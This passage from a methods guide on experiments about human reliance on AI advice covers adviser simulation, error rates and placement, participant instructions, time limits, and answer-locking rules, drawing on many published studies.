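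The evidence for this argument is mixed. Salimzadeh and colleagues cite experiments in which people caught fewer of a model's errors, or performed worse with its help, when they saw more facts. They also cite one in which complexity had no effect. Their scoring is also crude, because it leaves out stakes and treats a table and an intricate plot as equally easy to read. It also counts every case as a step, so a 50-case session scores higher than a 10-case session of the same task, although the number of cases has more to do with fatigue than difficulty.

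The three quantities are still worth reporting because they show readers how much two tasks differ. A researcher who wants to claim that a finding generalizes should run at least two tasks that differ on these quantities. If Tsuchiya and Baba had run only their income task, they would have missed the under-reliance in the reoffending task.

### A real, recorded or simulated adviser

The researcher can run a real model during the session, show outputs recorded from one beforehand, or write the recommendations herself. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 15 used real AI and 7 used a simulated adviser.

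A live model makes the kinds of mistakes its users would meet, and it can answer questions. But the researcher doesn't control how many mistakes each participant sees. If each answer in a 40-case session has an independent 80% chance of being right, the average participant gets 8 wrong recommendations, with a standard deviation of √(40 × 0.8 × 0.2), or about 2.5. Some people would get 4 and others 12, and they would form different opinions of the adviser.

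Showing every participant the same recorded model outputs removes this variation. The mistakes are still real, and the researcher can select cases to reach the accuracy she wants. However, participants can't converse with the adviser. The wrong recommendations also fall on cases that were hard for the model, and if those cases are hard for people too, over-reliance will look worse than it would on ordinary cases.

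With a simulated adviser, the researcher can attach wrong advice to any case and choose the type of error. But the invented errors may not resemble those of a real AI, or participants may not believe that an AI is advising them. Collins points out that findings from a fake adviser generalise only if people believe in it and treat it as they would a real one, and that researchers rarely test either assumption. He also thinks technical difficulty is now a weaker excuse for simulating an adviser, because a language model can do the job for many tasks.

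Jones and colleagues instructed a live language model to argue for a particular answer, right or wrong, so they could control its advice while still letting people converse with it. The model sometimes had trouble defending a false answer coherently. A model instructed to mislead may also argue differently from one that makes a mistake on its own, so this method suits studies of persuasion better than studies of ordinary error.

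Recorded outputs are usually the best choice for an adviser that only displays a prediction. A simulated adviser is worth its drawbacks when the experiment requires wrong advice on particular cases.

### How many wrong recommendations

Suppose a participant judges 40 cases with an adviser that is 80% accurate, so 8 of its recommendations are wrong. If she follows 3 of those 8, her over-reliance rate is 37.5%, and following one more would make it 50%. If her true rate is 40%, the standard error of her measured rate is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 8), or about 17 percentage points. Eight wrong recommendations per participant are therefore too few to rank individuals, though they can be enough to compare sufficiently large groups.

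We can tell whether a wrong recommendation changed the participant's mind only if she initially disagreed with it, which won't be true of all 8. If the cases have two possible answers and she is right 65% of the time alone, she will at first disagree with about 5 of the wrong recommendations and about 11 of the right ones. With a 95% accurate adviser, she would see only 2 wrong recommendations and initially disagree with about one.

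Lowering the adviser's accuracy to get more errors also changes how people treat it. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 Americans watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and get one, three or five wrong. They then bid for chances to use the tool, with a reward of 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five.

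If success had depended only on the tool, a chance would have been worth 45, 35 and 25 cents. People noticed the errors, but their bids fell by only 6 cents while the value fell by 20. This comparison is rough because participants had to write the tool's instructions themselves. Anthis and colleagues had also expected errors on simple diagrams to put people off more than errors on complex ones, but found no significant difference.

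An accuracy of 80% is a sensible compromise for a study of how people respond to advice in general. If the study is about a particular product, the adviser should be about as accurate as the product. If the adviser then makes too few errors, the researcher can add a second group with a less accurate adviser and check whether the effect she is studying changes.

### Where to place them

An early error is a large share of the evidence a participant has about the adviser. Suppose she starts out as confident as if she had already seen it get 8 of 10 cases right. If it is wrong on the first case, her estimate of its accuracy should fall to 8/11, or 73%. If it is instead right on the first 20 cases and wrong on the next, her estimate should be 28/31, or 90%.

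Nourani and colleagues found that, contrary to this arithmetic, order still made a difference after everyone had seen the same cases. They showed the 19 correct labels first to some people and the 21 wrong ones first to others. Among participants with training in entomology, those who saw the wrong labels first began with low trust that hardly rose, and afterwards they estimated the classifier's accuracy as lower than those who had seen the correct labels first did. Order made no significant difference to novices, probably because they couldn't spot the errors. These sequences were extreme, and participants rated the labels rather than making decisions of their own.

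*The Trust Recovery Journey* (Kahr, Rooks and colleagues, 2024) used a more ordinary sequence. Its 208 participants judged 14 legal cases before and after seeing advice. Trust fell after both early and late errors, but reliance on the advice fell significantly only after early ones. Both trust and reliance then recovered.

Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, seem to have found the opposite. Their simulated classifier raised at most one false alarm in 14 images, and trust was lowest when the false alarm came last (3.01 out of 5, against 3.11 when it came first). After a severe false alarm on the last image, trust averaged 2.72. But participants rated their trust only once, at the end, so those who saw the false alarm first had seen 13 correct answers before giving their rating. The two studies are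 compatible if trust drops after an error and then recovers, in which case a single rating at the end depends heavily on the last few cases.

People also have to find out that the adviser was wrong. When Jones and colleagues revealed the right answer after each conversation, people later followed a consistently right assistant 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) reports that participants who received feedback trusted the AI less on the case after it had misled them, and their later performance suffered. A study of how people learn about an adviser therefore needs feedback, but a study of how to present advice is usually better without it, because each response then depends less on the one before.

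| Study | Cases per person | Wrong recommendations | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buçinca and colleagues | 24 | 6 | Cases 4, 7, 11, 16, 22 and 23 |
| Nourani and colleagues | 40 | 21 | All at the start or all at the end |
| Freel and colleagues | 14 | 1 or none | First, last or random |
| Anthis and colleagues | 10 demonstrations | 1, 3 or 5 | On the simplest or the most complex diagrams |
| Jones and colleagues | 4, then a final test case | 0, 2 or 4 | Among the first four cases |

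In the 40-case example, the researcher can divide the session into four blocks of ten and put two wrong recommendations in each. She should keep them out of the first three cases and the last two, and vary their positions between participants so that nobody can find a pattern and no position always brings bad advice. A few correct recommendations at the start let people settle in, but a long run of them builds trust that the adviser doesn't deserve. (Swaroop and colleagues' adviser, in their work on time pressure, was 70% accurate and always right at first.)

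If the adviser is simulated, she can also rotate its errors across participants. She splits the 40 cases into five sets of eight and gives each fifth of the participants wrong advice on a different set. For every case, 20% of participants then get wrong advice and the rest get right advice, so differences in difficulty between cases cannot explain why people respond differently to right and wrong advice. She can't do this with a model's recorded outputs, because the cases the model got wrong are already fixed.

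### What to tell participants

Participants who aren't told how accurate the adviser is will guess. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, reliance on language models started high and fell only when people saw evidence of errors. If the study is about how well people use advice, it is better to tell them that the adviser is right on about 80% of cases like the ones they will see. The figure should be approximate if participants also get feedback, because someone who knows that exactly 8 of 40 recommendations are wrong, and has already counted 8 errors, can safely copy the rest.

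If participants are told how accurate the AI is, the figure should describe the cases they will judge. Collins criticises an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues on anchoring, the tendency to stick too closely to a first piece of information. The researchers told participants that a model was 85% accurate and chose practice cases on which this was true. The model was 66.5% accurate on the full test set. After the researchers reversed some of its predictions, the advice in the main task was right 58.3% of the time. They defended this by arguing that an AI can also be less accurate in use than in testing. Collins replies that participants had been given good reason to trust the model, so following it was not clearly a bias.

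Researchers who write the recommendations themselves and tell participants that an AI produced them are also using deception. Experimental economists effectively ban deception, while psychologists allow it with ethical safeguards and a debriefing. The economists' reasons are partly practical, since people who suspect a trick behave differently. In Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, those who suspected deception were less likely to go along with the group. Suspicious participants may similarly reject good advice, which the researcher would record as under-reliance. Online workers who take part in many studies may also carry their suspicion into the next one.

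Using recorded outputs avoids most of the deception, since the researcher can truthfully say that an AI system made these recommendations earlier. If she still needs deception, she can follow Jones and colleagues, whose consent form warned that the study involved some deception and promised a full explanation afterwards. Before explaining, she should ask participants whether they believed the advice came from an AI, and report how many did not. The debriefing should also correct the wrong recommendations, particularly about health or money, because people who got no feedback may otherwise leave believing them.

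### Keeping the adviser the same

If the adviser runs live, the researcher should request a specific dated version of the model, because a general product name may refer to a different model next month. She also needs to keep the model's instructions, settings and tools, such as web search, the same throughout the experiment, and to save every answer with the time and model version. Running a small set of test cases each day will help her notice unannounced changes by the provider.

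Researchers should randomly assign participants throughout data collection, so that both groups take part every day. An update to the AI adviser then affects both groups equally, and researchers can compare results before and after it. If one group took part in March and the other in April, the effect of an update between the two would look like an effect of the experiment.

Providers also retire models, after which nobody can repeat a live study exactly. Saved outputs let other researchers show the same advice to new participants, at least when the adviser doesn't converse, but the adviser will still become obsolete. Collins complains that many experiments with language models are out of date by the time they are published. It is therefore safer to build a study around a question that will still matter when the model is obsolete, such as whether people catch more errors when they answer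 before seeing the advice.

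## Setting the time limit

An experiment needs a time limit if the people who do the real job have one, or if the researcher wants to know how hurrying changes the way people use advice. Otherwise she can let participants take as long as they like and record their times.

A time limit does not always create pressure. Someone who needs 15 seconds for a case will hardly notice a 60-second limit. A paper in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes this point, citing earlier work by Ordóñez, Benson and Pittarello, and describes models that calculate pressure from the time available and the time required. The right limit therefore depends on how fast the participants work.

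### Kinds of time pressure

A hard deadline suits jobs in which people must act before the chance passes. It gives everyone the same maximum time, but some answers will be missing, mostly from slow readers and on hard cases. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi et al., 2020) gave participants a fixed time for each case and did not let them move on early. Online workers often want to finish quickly, and a fixed time removes their reason to rush, but anyone who answers early has to wait.

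With a soft timer, late answers still count, so the data are complete. But participants can ignore the timer, so the researcher should report how often they overran. She can also make the limit stricter while still accepting late answers. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2025) had pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, and blurred each image 7.5 seconds into a ten-second countdown. Experts could still type an estimate after that, but they could no longer study the tissue.

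In many workplaces nobody times individual cases. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that pathologists feel time pressure from the number of specimens they have to get through, not from a countdown on each one. Researchers can imitate this by giving participants a fixed period to judge as many cases as possible. Participants then decide which cases deserve more time, as they would at work. However, fast participants see more cases than slow ones, and so more wrong AI recommendations. The pressure may also be weak until the period is nearly over.

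In an emergency, information arrives as events unfold. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) reproduced this in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* by having doctors decide on treatment while listening to spoken reports about injured children. Participants can't read ahead, so part of the pressure comes from listening and deciding at the same time. The researcher also has to choose when in the report the advice appears.

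### How many seconds

The limit should come from the job and from a pilot. Suppose a hospital's software logs show that staff take a median of 20 seconds per case on quiet days and 14 seconds on the busy days that interest the researcher. On busy days, then, they have about 70% of the time they would like. Her participants, once trained, take a median of 40 seconds when nobody hurries them. A limit of 28 seconds would put them under roughly the same pressure. She should then run a second pilot with the limit in place, to see how many answers come late and whether people feel hurried. (The logs need cleaning first, since a case can stay open while its reader is on the phone.)

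If she copied the 14-second limit instead, participants would have about a third of the time they need, and the study would mostly measure how fast they read.

Professionals and novices can differ a lot in speed even on tasks that both can do. In *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?*, Stewart, Anise and colleagues (2026) timed product designers and product managers on the same design tasks. Among those who finished, converting an app screen to dark mode took designers about 8.5 minutes and managers about 14.5. A ten-minute limit would have given the average designer 18% more time than needed and the average manager 31% less. Managers would have needed about 17 minutes to have the same margin as designers.

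Equal time pressure does not make novices think like professionals, who may recognise at a glance what a novice has to work out. Some real deadlines are also fixed in seconds, regardless of the operator's skill. A researcher making a claim about what operators do in ten seconds needs participants who can do the job in about that time, which usually means professionals.

Even within one group, a single time limit puts more pressure on slow people than on fast ones. The researcher can instead set each person's limit at, say, 70% of their median time on the last few practice cases. This works if people take the practice seriously and have stopped getting faster by the end. Someone who clicked through the practice without reading would get a limit that is far too short.

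Researchers have set time limits using both calculation and pilot testing. Rosbach and colleagues started with the keystroke-level model, which adds up the time a person needs for the hand movements and mental preparation to enter an answer, and got about 7 seconds. Pilot testers found this too short, so the researchers raised the limit to 10 seconds, the average time per slide of their fastest tester. Most of the experts were therefore probably under severe time pressure. Rastogi and colleagues first ran a short version of their study, then chose limits of 10, 15, 20 and 25 seconds to cover the range from barely enough time to plenty.

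A time limit can make people work faster even when it gives them enough time. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, asked 302 online workers whether hotel reviews were genuine. People took about 30 seconds per review without a timer, but about 20 when a bonus depended on answering correctly within 30 seconds. A pilot should therefore measure how long people take with and without the timer.

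The researcher also has to decide whether the unhurried group gets a longer time limit or none. *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (2025) compares a 15-second limit with a 4-second one. This comparison measures the effect of a shorter limit, and it may understate the difference between working with a deadline and working without one.

### Swaroop and colleagues' alien clinic

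*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) reports the most useful experiments for choosing a time limit. Participants recruited online played doctors treating sick aliens. Each alien had a list of symptoms and its own set of rules, such as that migraine, thirst, bloating and low blood pressure together call for tranquillisers. Some symptoms were not listed, so participants first had to work them out from other rules.

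Two medicines were correct for each alien, but one was better because it accounted for more of the symptoms. The better medicine scored 1, the other correct one 0.5 and a wrong one 0. Nobody knows alien medicine in advance, so all participants started equal, and the screen showed everything they needed to check the advice. The adviser recommended the better medicine 60% of the time, the other correct one 20% and a wrong one 20%.

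Some participants had no adviser. Others saw a recommendation and a short explanation, either together with the case or after giving a first answer, which they could then change. The rest got a random mixture of these arrangements.

Participants under pressure saw two timers. One counted down the whole work period. The other counted down a recommended 60 seconds per alien, turned orange with 10 seconds left and red at zero, and then kept counting into negative numbers. If participants had answered before seeing the advice, this second timer restarted at 20 seconds when the advice appeared. It was meant to keep the pressure even, since people who saw only the first timer might have relaxed until near the end.

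Participants with and without timers worked for the same length of time and had to treat as many aliens as they could. The experiments therefore tested the effect of seeing a clock more than the effect of having less time.

In the first experiment, 159 people worked four five-minute shifts, alternately with and without timers. Among those who saw the advice with the case, the timers raised over-reliance only from 51% to 56%, which could well be chance (p = 0.13). The order of the shifts helps to explain why the difference was small. People who began without timers worked faster in their second untimed shift than in their first, keeping up the pace of the timed shift in between. Swaroop and colleagues suggest that people learn a quick way of doing the task and stick with it, even if it makes them somewhat less accurate.

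In the second experiment, each of 316 people had a single 20-minute period, either with timers throughout or without them. When the advice was shown with the case, over-reliance was 41% without timers and 59% with them (p = 0.008).

| Advice shown with the case | Over-reliance without timers | Over-reliance with timers | Seconds per alien without timers | Seconds per alien with timers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
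| Experiment 1, same people in both conditions | 51% | 56% | 48 | 39 |
| Experiment 2, separate groups | 41% | 59% | 76 | 41 |

The results with timers are almost the same in both experiments. The results without timers are very different, and carry-over is the likely reason, because most of the untimed shifts in the first experiment came after a timed one. (The experiments also differed in their participants and in the length of the work periods, which may account for some of the gap.)

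When people answered before seeing the advice, over-reliance rose by less in the second experiment, from 36% to 44%. Swaroop and colleagues conclude that time pressure affects some kinds of assistance more than others. That is plausible, but each of these rates has a standard error of 4 or 5 points, so the difference between a rise of 18 points and one of 8 could easily be due to chance.

Their definition of over-reliance is also broader than usual. It includes following the adviser when it recommends the lesser of the two correct medicines, as it did in about half of its bad recommendations. A hurried doctor may reasonably accept the lesser medicine because it still works.

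Time pressure reduced accuracy only slightly among people who saw the advice with the case. Their average score fell from 0.77 to 0.74, while the average for people with no adviser fell from 0.66 to 0.51. At the speeds in the table, a participant in the second experiment would treat about 16 aliens in 20 minutes without timers and 29 with them. The timed participants made slightly worse decisions but treated far more patients, so whether the pressure did harm depends on whether untreated patients count.

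### Carry-over and the choice of groups

A researcher comparing timed with untimed work should normally use different people for each, because carry-over from one condition to the other can shrink the effect. In the alien clinic, carry-over seems to have cut an 18-point difference to 5 points, and detecting the smaller difference takes about 13 times as many people. Without carry-over, testing the same people both ways would need about a quarter as many participants as separate groups for the same precision, if people's over-reliance in one condition has a correlation of 0.5 with their over-reliance in the other. Combining these rough figures, testing the same people both ways would need about three times as many participants as using separate groups.

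A study of pathologists or surgeons may have too few participants for separate timed and untimed groups. The researcher can instead have each participant do timed and untimed work in separate sessions and randomize the order. Comparing just the first sessions then provides a check, since nobody has yet worked under the other condition. If everyone did the untimed work first, no haste would carry over into it, but the effect of the timer would be mixed up with the effects of practice and tiredness.

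### Which part of the trial to time

Rastogi and colleagues asked 47 online workers to predict whether students would pass a class, with an AI's prediction on the screen from the start. Each person did one block of cases at each of the four time limits. In two cases per block, the researchers had reversed a correct AI prediction to make it wrong. Participants rejected these reversed predictions 48% of the time with 10 seconds and 67% of the time with 25. Rastogi and colleagues interpret this as a sign that people anchor on the AI's answer and need time to overcome it. The evidence is fairly weak, because the confidence interval for the estimated gain of 1 percentage point per extra second runs from 0.1 to 1.8.

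Their second experiment, with 479 people, tested a way to use the finding. One group had 25 seconds for cases on which the AI was unsure and 10 seconds for the rest, while a second group had about 17.5 seconds for every case. Overall, the first group was right 61% of the time and the second 61.5%. On cases where the AI was both unsure and wrong, the first group was right 37.5% of the time and the second 36.4%, so the extra seconds made almost no difference. Another group had the same limits as the first but was also told whether the AI's confidence was low or high, and it was right on 43.8% of these cases. More time may help people reject bad advice mainly when they have a reason to spend that time checking the advice.

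In the experiments in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration* (Cao, Gomez and Huang, 2023), people gave a first answer, saw the AI's advice, and then made a final decision. The researchers separately varied the time allowed for the first answer and for the final decision. The effects of shortening the time for the first answer depended on the task. Shortening the time for the final decision made people follow the AI less, which seems to contradict Rastogi and colleagues.

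Mastrianni and colleagues suggest that hurried people tend to stay with whichever answer came first, which would explain both results. The first answer is the AI's if it is on the screen from the start, and the person's own if they answer before seeing it. If so, whether time pressure increases reliance on AI depends on the screen layout.

In the pathology study, 28 experts estimated tumour cells in 20 images without help and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. Half of the images in each round had the ten-second timer. Rosbach and colleagues measured how far each expert's second estimate moved from the first towards the AI's, on a scale from 0 (no movement) to 1 (adopting the AI's figure). The average was 0.49 without the timer and 0.55 with it (p = 0.005).

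Some of that rise may reflect inconsistency rather than reliance. The measure counts any difference between an expert's two estimates as movement, even in the wrong direction, and hurried estimates probably vary more from one session to the next. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a rise from 0.48 to 0.54 in what appear to be the same 28 experts, so it should probably not count as a second confirmation.

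Rosbach and colleagues had also expected hurried experts to favour advice that agreed with their own earlier mistakes. Experts showed this tendency with and without the timer, but it was slightly weaker under time pressure. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that hurried experts accept the AI's figure whether or not it agrees with their own. But the difference between the two conditions is small, and they judged it by comparing two separate statistical models by eye.

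Haduong and Smith's participants gave a first answer before seeing the advice. The bonus deadline made them worse at using the advice, most clearly when a language model had written an explanation. They corrected fewer of their own mistakes after right advice and gave up more of their right answers after wrong advice. They seem to have become worse at telling good advice from bad. Haduong and Smith instead attribute the results to heavier reliance on the AI, and one participant did report simply going along with it on timed cases, but heavier reliance should have led people to correct more of their mistakes.

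| Study | When the advice appeared | What the researchers changed | What hurried people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swaroop and colleagues, experiment 2 | With the case | Added timers | Followed bad advice 59% of the time instead of 41% |
| Swaroop and colleagues, experiment 2 | After a first answer | Added timers | Followed bad advice 44% of the time instead of 36%, which may be chance |
| Rastogi and colleagues, experiment 1 | With the case | Cut 25 seconds to 10 | Accepted reversed predictions 52% of the time instead of 33% |
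| Cao and colleagues | After a first answer | Cut the time for the final decision | Followed the AI less |
| Rosbach and colleagues | With the image, at least two weeks after an unaided estimate | Added a ten-second timer | Moved slightly further towards the AI's estimate |
| Haduong and Smith | After a first answer | Added a 30-second deadline for the bonus | Made less use of right advice and gave in more to wrong advice |

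In the studies by Rastogi and colleagues, Rosbach and colleagues, and Haduong and Smith, each participant worked at more than one level of pressure. If haste carried over into the slower trials, the true effects are larger than the reported ones.

*Offloading Score* (2026) proposes a measure of how much people rely on AI when programming, and tests it by giving one group an hour for a task and another group four hours. Citing "robust evidence", it assumes that time pressure increases reliance, so a valid measure must give the one-hour group higher scores. Given the results in the table, a valid measure could fail this test because the assumption is wrong for the task.

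If people answer before seeing the advice, the researcher should set a separate time limit for each part of the trial, as Swaroop and colleagues did. With a single 60-second limit, someone who spends 50 seconds on her first answer has 10 left for the advice, while a faster person may have 40. Slower people would then be under the most time pressure when the study measures their reliance on the advice.

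### Advice that comes too late

Mastrianni and colleagues played 35 medical professionals twelve reports based on real cases of injured children. The participants had to decide, among other things, whether each child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. The reports lasted 73 to 108 seconds, and the hard deadline came 30 seconds after each one ended. In a pilot with four people, this limit had forced some decisions but left enough time for most. In half of the cases, a simulated adviser gave its recommendations when the report ended, and it was right on nine of twelve.

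With the recommendations and an on-screen summary of the patient's condition, the odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times the odds without AI support. Everyone worked under the same deadline, so the study shows that an adviser can help professionals under time pressure, but not how the time pressure itself affected them.

It also shows that advice can often arrive too late. Participants made about half of their first decisions before hearing the results of the physical examination. In 134 of the 408 decisions for which the adviser had a recommendation, they had answered and moved on before the recommendation appeared. This may be partly why their accuracy did not detectably depend on whether the recommendation was right.

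Participants who never saw the advice can neither follow nor reject it, so counting their correct answers as resistance to bad advice would overstate how well people resist it. Researchers should report the result for all decisions, along with the share in which the participant saw the advice. Analysing only the people who waited for the advice would bias the result, because they were probably less sure of themselves or had harder cases. Keeping participants on the screen until the advice appears would make the experiment less realistic, since a doctor with a bleeding patient would not wait for it.

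### Missed deadlines

In Mastrianni and colleagues' study, participants ran out of time on only 8 of 816 decisions, too few to affect the results. With a tighter limit, the conclusion can depend on how the researcher counts missed decisions. For example, people might miss 15% of cases under a short deadline and get 70% of the rest right, but miss 2% under a long deadline and get 68% of the rest right. If the researcher drops the missed cases, accuracy is slightly higher under the short deadline. If she counts them as errors, accuracy is about 60% under the short deadline and 67% under the long one.

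Dropping cases where participants miss the deadline is usually the worst choice, because people miss it more often on hard cases and a short deadline makes them miss more. How to count these cases instead depends on what would happen at work. If no decision means no treatment, a missed deadline counts as a decision not to treat. If the system carries out its own recommendation when nobody objects, a missed deadline counts as following the adviser. Participants should know the rule before they start, since it affects how willing they are to miss the deadline.

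If the job doesn't suggest a rule for scoring missed cases, the researcher can report them as a separate outcome and show how much they could change the result. For example, a participant who follows 3 of 8 wrong recommendations, rejects 3 and misses 2 has an over-reliance rate between 38% and 63%, depending on how the missed cases are counted. If that range is too wide to be useful, the time limit is too short for a study of reliance. The researcher should check this in the pilot and set the rule for missed cases before collecting the main data.

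With a soft timer, the researcher also collects late answers, but she must decide whether they count as decisions made under pressure. It is best to keep them in the main analysis and report how many there were, because removing them would leave only the people who kept to the time limit.

Rules for excluding careless participants can also interfere with a study of time pressure. Swaroop and colleagues removed people who spent less than 3 seconds on at least three cases. That is a sensible test of attention when nobody is hurrying, but a timer may make people answer without reading. If the rule excludes many more people from the timed group, it may hide part of the time limit's effect.

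### Time as a limit and time as a result

Organisations often buy an AI adviser to save time, and may want one study to show both how much time it saves and how people use it under pressure. A study with a hard deadline can't measure the time saved properly. Suppose a case takes 40 seconds without the adviser and 25 with it. Under a 30-second deadline, the researcher would record at most 30 seconds without it, so the saving would look like at most 5 seconds instead of 15. Under a 20-second deadline, both times would be capped at 20 seconds and the saving would disappear. A study with fixed slots can't measure a saving either, because everyone spends the same time on each case.

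Soft timers let decision times vary but still influence them. In Swaroop and colleagues' second experiment, people who saw the advice with the case were 10 seconds faster per alien than people without an adviser when there were no timers, but only 3 seconds faster when there were. Mastrianni and colleagues found no sign that AI support slowed doctors down. They measured each decision time as a share of the time allowed, because the reports differed in length. But doctors made most of their final decisions while the report was still playing, so the pace of the report probably influenced their timing more than the AI did.

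Stewart and colleagues' trial used completion time as its outcome. Fifty product designers and fifty product managers completed three tasks editing the design of a social media app, and half of each group used an AI tool called Figma Make. A moderator started the clock and stopped it only after checking that the design matched a target image, so participants couldn't save time by doing worse work. Participants with the tool finished about 20% faster on average across the three tasks.

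That figure covers only people who completed the tasks, and the tool affected who completed them. On the hardest task, which was to add a panel for comments, the tool raised the completion rate among product managers by 38 percentage points, from roughly 37% to 75%. The managers who succeeded without the tool were probably more skilled, so comparing them with the larger group who succeeded with it is likely to understate the time saved. The researchers acknowledge this problem. They work for Figma, which makes the tool, but an outside firm recruited the participants and ran the sessions.

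It is better to include unfinished attempts. If someone gives up after 40 minutes, the researcher knows the task would have taken that person longer, and survival analysis can use that information. Medical researchers use the same methods for patients who are still alive when a trial ends. A study of time saved can also have a generous time limit for practical reasons, provided that few people reach it and the researcher treats those who do like those who give up.

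A team that wants to measure both time savings and behaviour under time pressure should recruit separate groups, some with a deadline and some without. It should report accuracy alongside the time saved, because participants can finish fastest by copying the adviser's answers.

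## Deciding when an answer becomes final

A time limit determines when a participant has to answer. The researcher must also decide which of the participant's answers counts and how long the participant can keep changing it. In a paper, the statement that participants "could not change their answers" might refer to any of three rules.

### Three ways to lock an answer

| Rule | Work it resembles | What it lets the researcher measure | What it prevents |
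|---|---|---|---|
| Locked first answer: the answer given before the advice stays on record | A radiologist saves a draft report, looks at the software's findings and amends the draft, and the system keeps both versions | Whether the participant changed her mind after seeing the advice | Meeting the case and the advice together, or rewriting the first opinion afterwards |
| Locked final answer: nobody can revise a submitted decision | A dispatcher sends an ambulance | What the participant decided at a known moment, with the information she had then | Correcting a slip, asking a colleague, using late information |
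| No return to earlier cases | A passport officer lets one traveller through and calls the next | How decisions change with experience, since each answer reflects only the cases so far | Comparing cases, or applying a lesson from a later case to an earlier one |

Participants may agonise over a locked first answer if they wrongly think it is binding, or click anything to reach the advice if they think it is worthless. It is worth checking that they understand the rule, as Tsuchiya and Baba did with their quiz question.

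One study can combine several rules. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists examined X-rays of dogs. Those who answered before seeing the AI's findings could revise their diagnoses while the X-ray was on the screen. Nobody could go back to an earlier X-ray, so an answer became final when the radiologist moved on to the next one.

An experiment should lock an answer at the point where the decision would take effect in the real job. A dispatcher can recall an ambulance but can't recover the lost minutes, so locking the answer imitates that job fairly well. A radiologist can amend a draft report until another doctor acts on it, so a study of that job should allow changes up to a stated point. Forbidding participants to return to earlier cases suits a study of passport control, but not one of insurance claims, where an assessor who notices a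 suspicious pattern in the tenth claim will probably reopen the third. If participants learn the right answer after each case, however, the researcher has to lock their answers, or they will go back and fix their mistakes.

### Where the advice comes in

Researchers use several names for the same few arrangements.

| Order | Other names | What it is good for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice with the case | AI-first, one-step, concurrent, AI-before | Imitating software whose output is already on the screen | Nobody knows what the participant would have answered alone |
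| Advice after a first answer | Human-first, two-step, sequential, AI-after, update | Seeing who changes her mind, and in which direction | The first answer may affect the final one |
| Advice on request | On demand | Seeing when people want help | Those who ask differ from those who don't |

*From Evidence to Decision* (2024) summarizes earlier comparisons in which people who saw the advice at once were faster and more confident, while people who answered first tended to follow wrong advice less often. Swaroop and colleagues gave some participants a random mixture of the two orders without timers. These participants took 60 seconds per alien when the advice was on the screen from the start and 95 seconds when they had to answer first. At those speeds, someone could treat 20 aliens in 20 minutes with immediate advice, but only about 13 when answering first.

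When people have to request advice, researchers also need to know whether they look for it at all. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) separates seeking advice from using it, in a game where participants make forecasts as city managers. In one block, the advice appears automatically after the first forecast, so revisions show how much weight people give it. In another, participants must enter a code within a time limit to get the advice. A researcher who used only the second block couldn't easily tell people who distrusted the advice from people who didn't bother to type the code.

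The adviser can also stay silent on some cases. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), participants made personal finance decisions with an AI that advised either every time or only sometimes. When the AI advised every time, people who considered themselves knowledgeable accepted less of its advice as the session went on, although the advice was always sound. Selective advice reduced this decline. A long session with advice on every case may therefore cause some of the under-reliance that the experiment measures.

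### Does answering first improve decisions?

A participant who has to answer before seeing the AI's recommendation must study the case herself, which gives her something to check the advice against. But changing her answer means admitting a mistake and redoing part of the work, so she may stick to it. Careful thought should make her reject more wrong advice and accept more right advice, whereas commitment to her first answer should make her reject more of both. To tell these effects apart, the researcher needs separate results for right and wrong advice.

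*The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen, 2019) reports the largest of these comparisons. In it, 1,156 online workers estimated the chance that defendants would break the terms of their pretrial release, and 732 estimated the chance that borrowers would default on a loan. Each worker judged 40 cases. One group had no algorithm, and another saw the algorithm's estimate with the case. In the "update" condition, people made an estimate, saw the algorithm's estimate and then made a second one. The score for each estimate was 1 minus the squared error, so a perfect score was 1.

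| Average score | Release before trial | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| People who never saw the algorithm | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| People who saw its estimate with the case | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| Update condition, first estimate | 0.772 | 0.799 |
| Update condition, final estimate | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| Algorithm alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

Green and Chen also express the results as a share of the gap between unaided people and the algorithm. In the release task, answering first closed 60% of that gap, compared with 46% when the estimate came with the case. In the loan task, the figures were 82% and 68%. The gap was small to begin with, so these percentages make the benefit look larger than it is. The scores differ by about 0.01 (p = 0.041 and 0.019). The result is encouraging because it appeared in both tasks, but neither p-value meets the 0.005 standard that Kelly and colleagues recommend.

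Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways of making people think before they accept advice. Participants had to answer before seeing the advice, click a button to see it, or wait 30 seconds for it. The 199 online workers looked at photographs of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a substitute. A simulated adviser misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the meals. For those meals, people chose the same wrong ingredient as the adviser 48% of the time across the three designs, compared with 64% for people who saw the advice and its explanation immediately.

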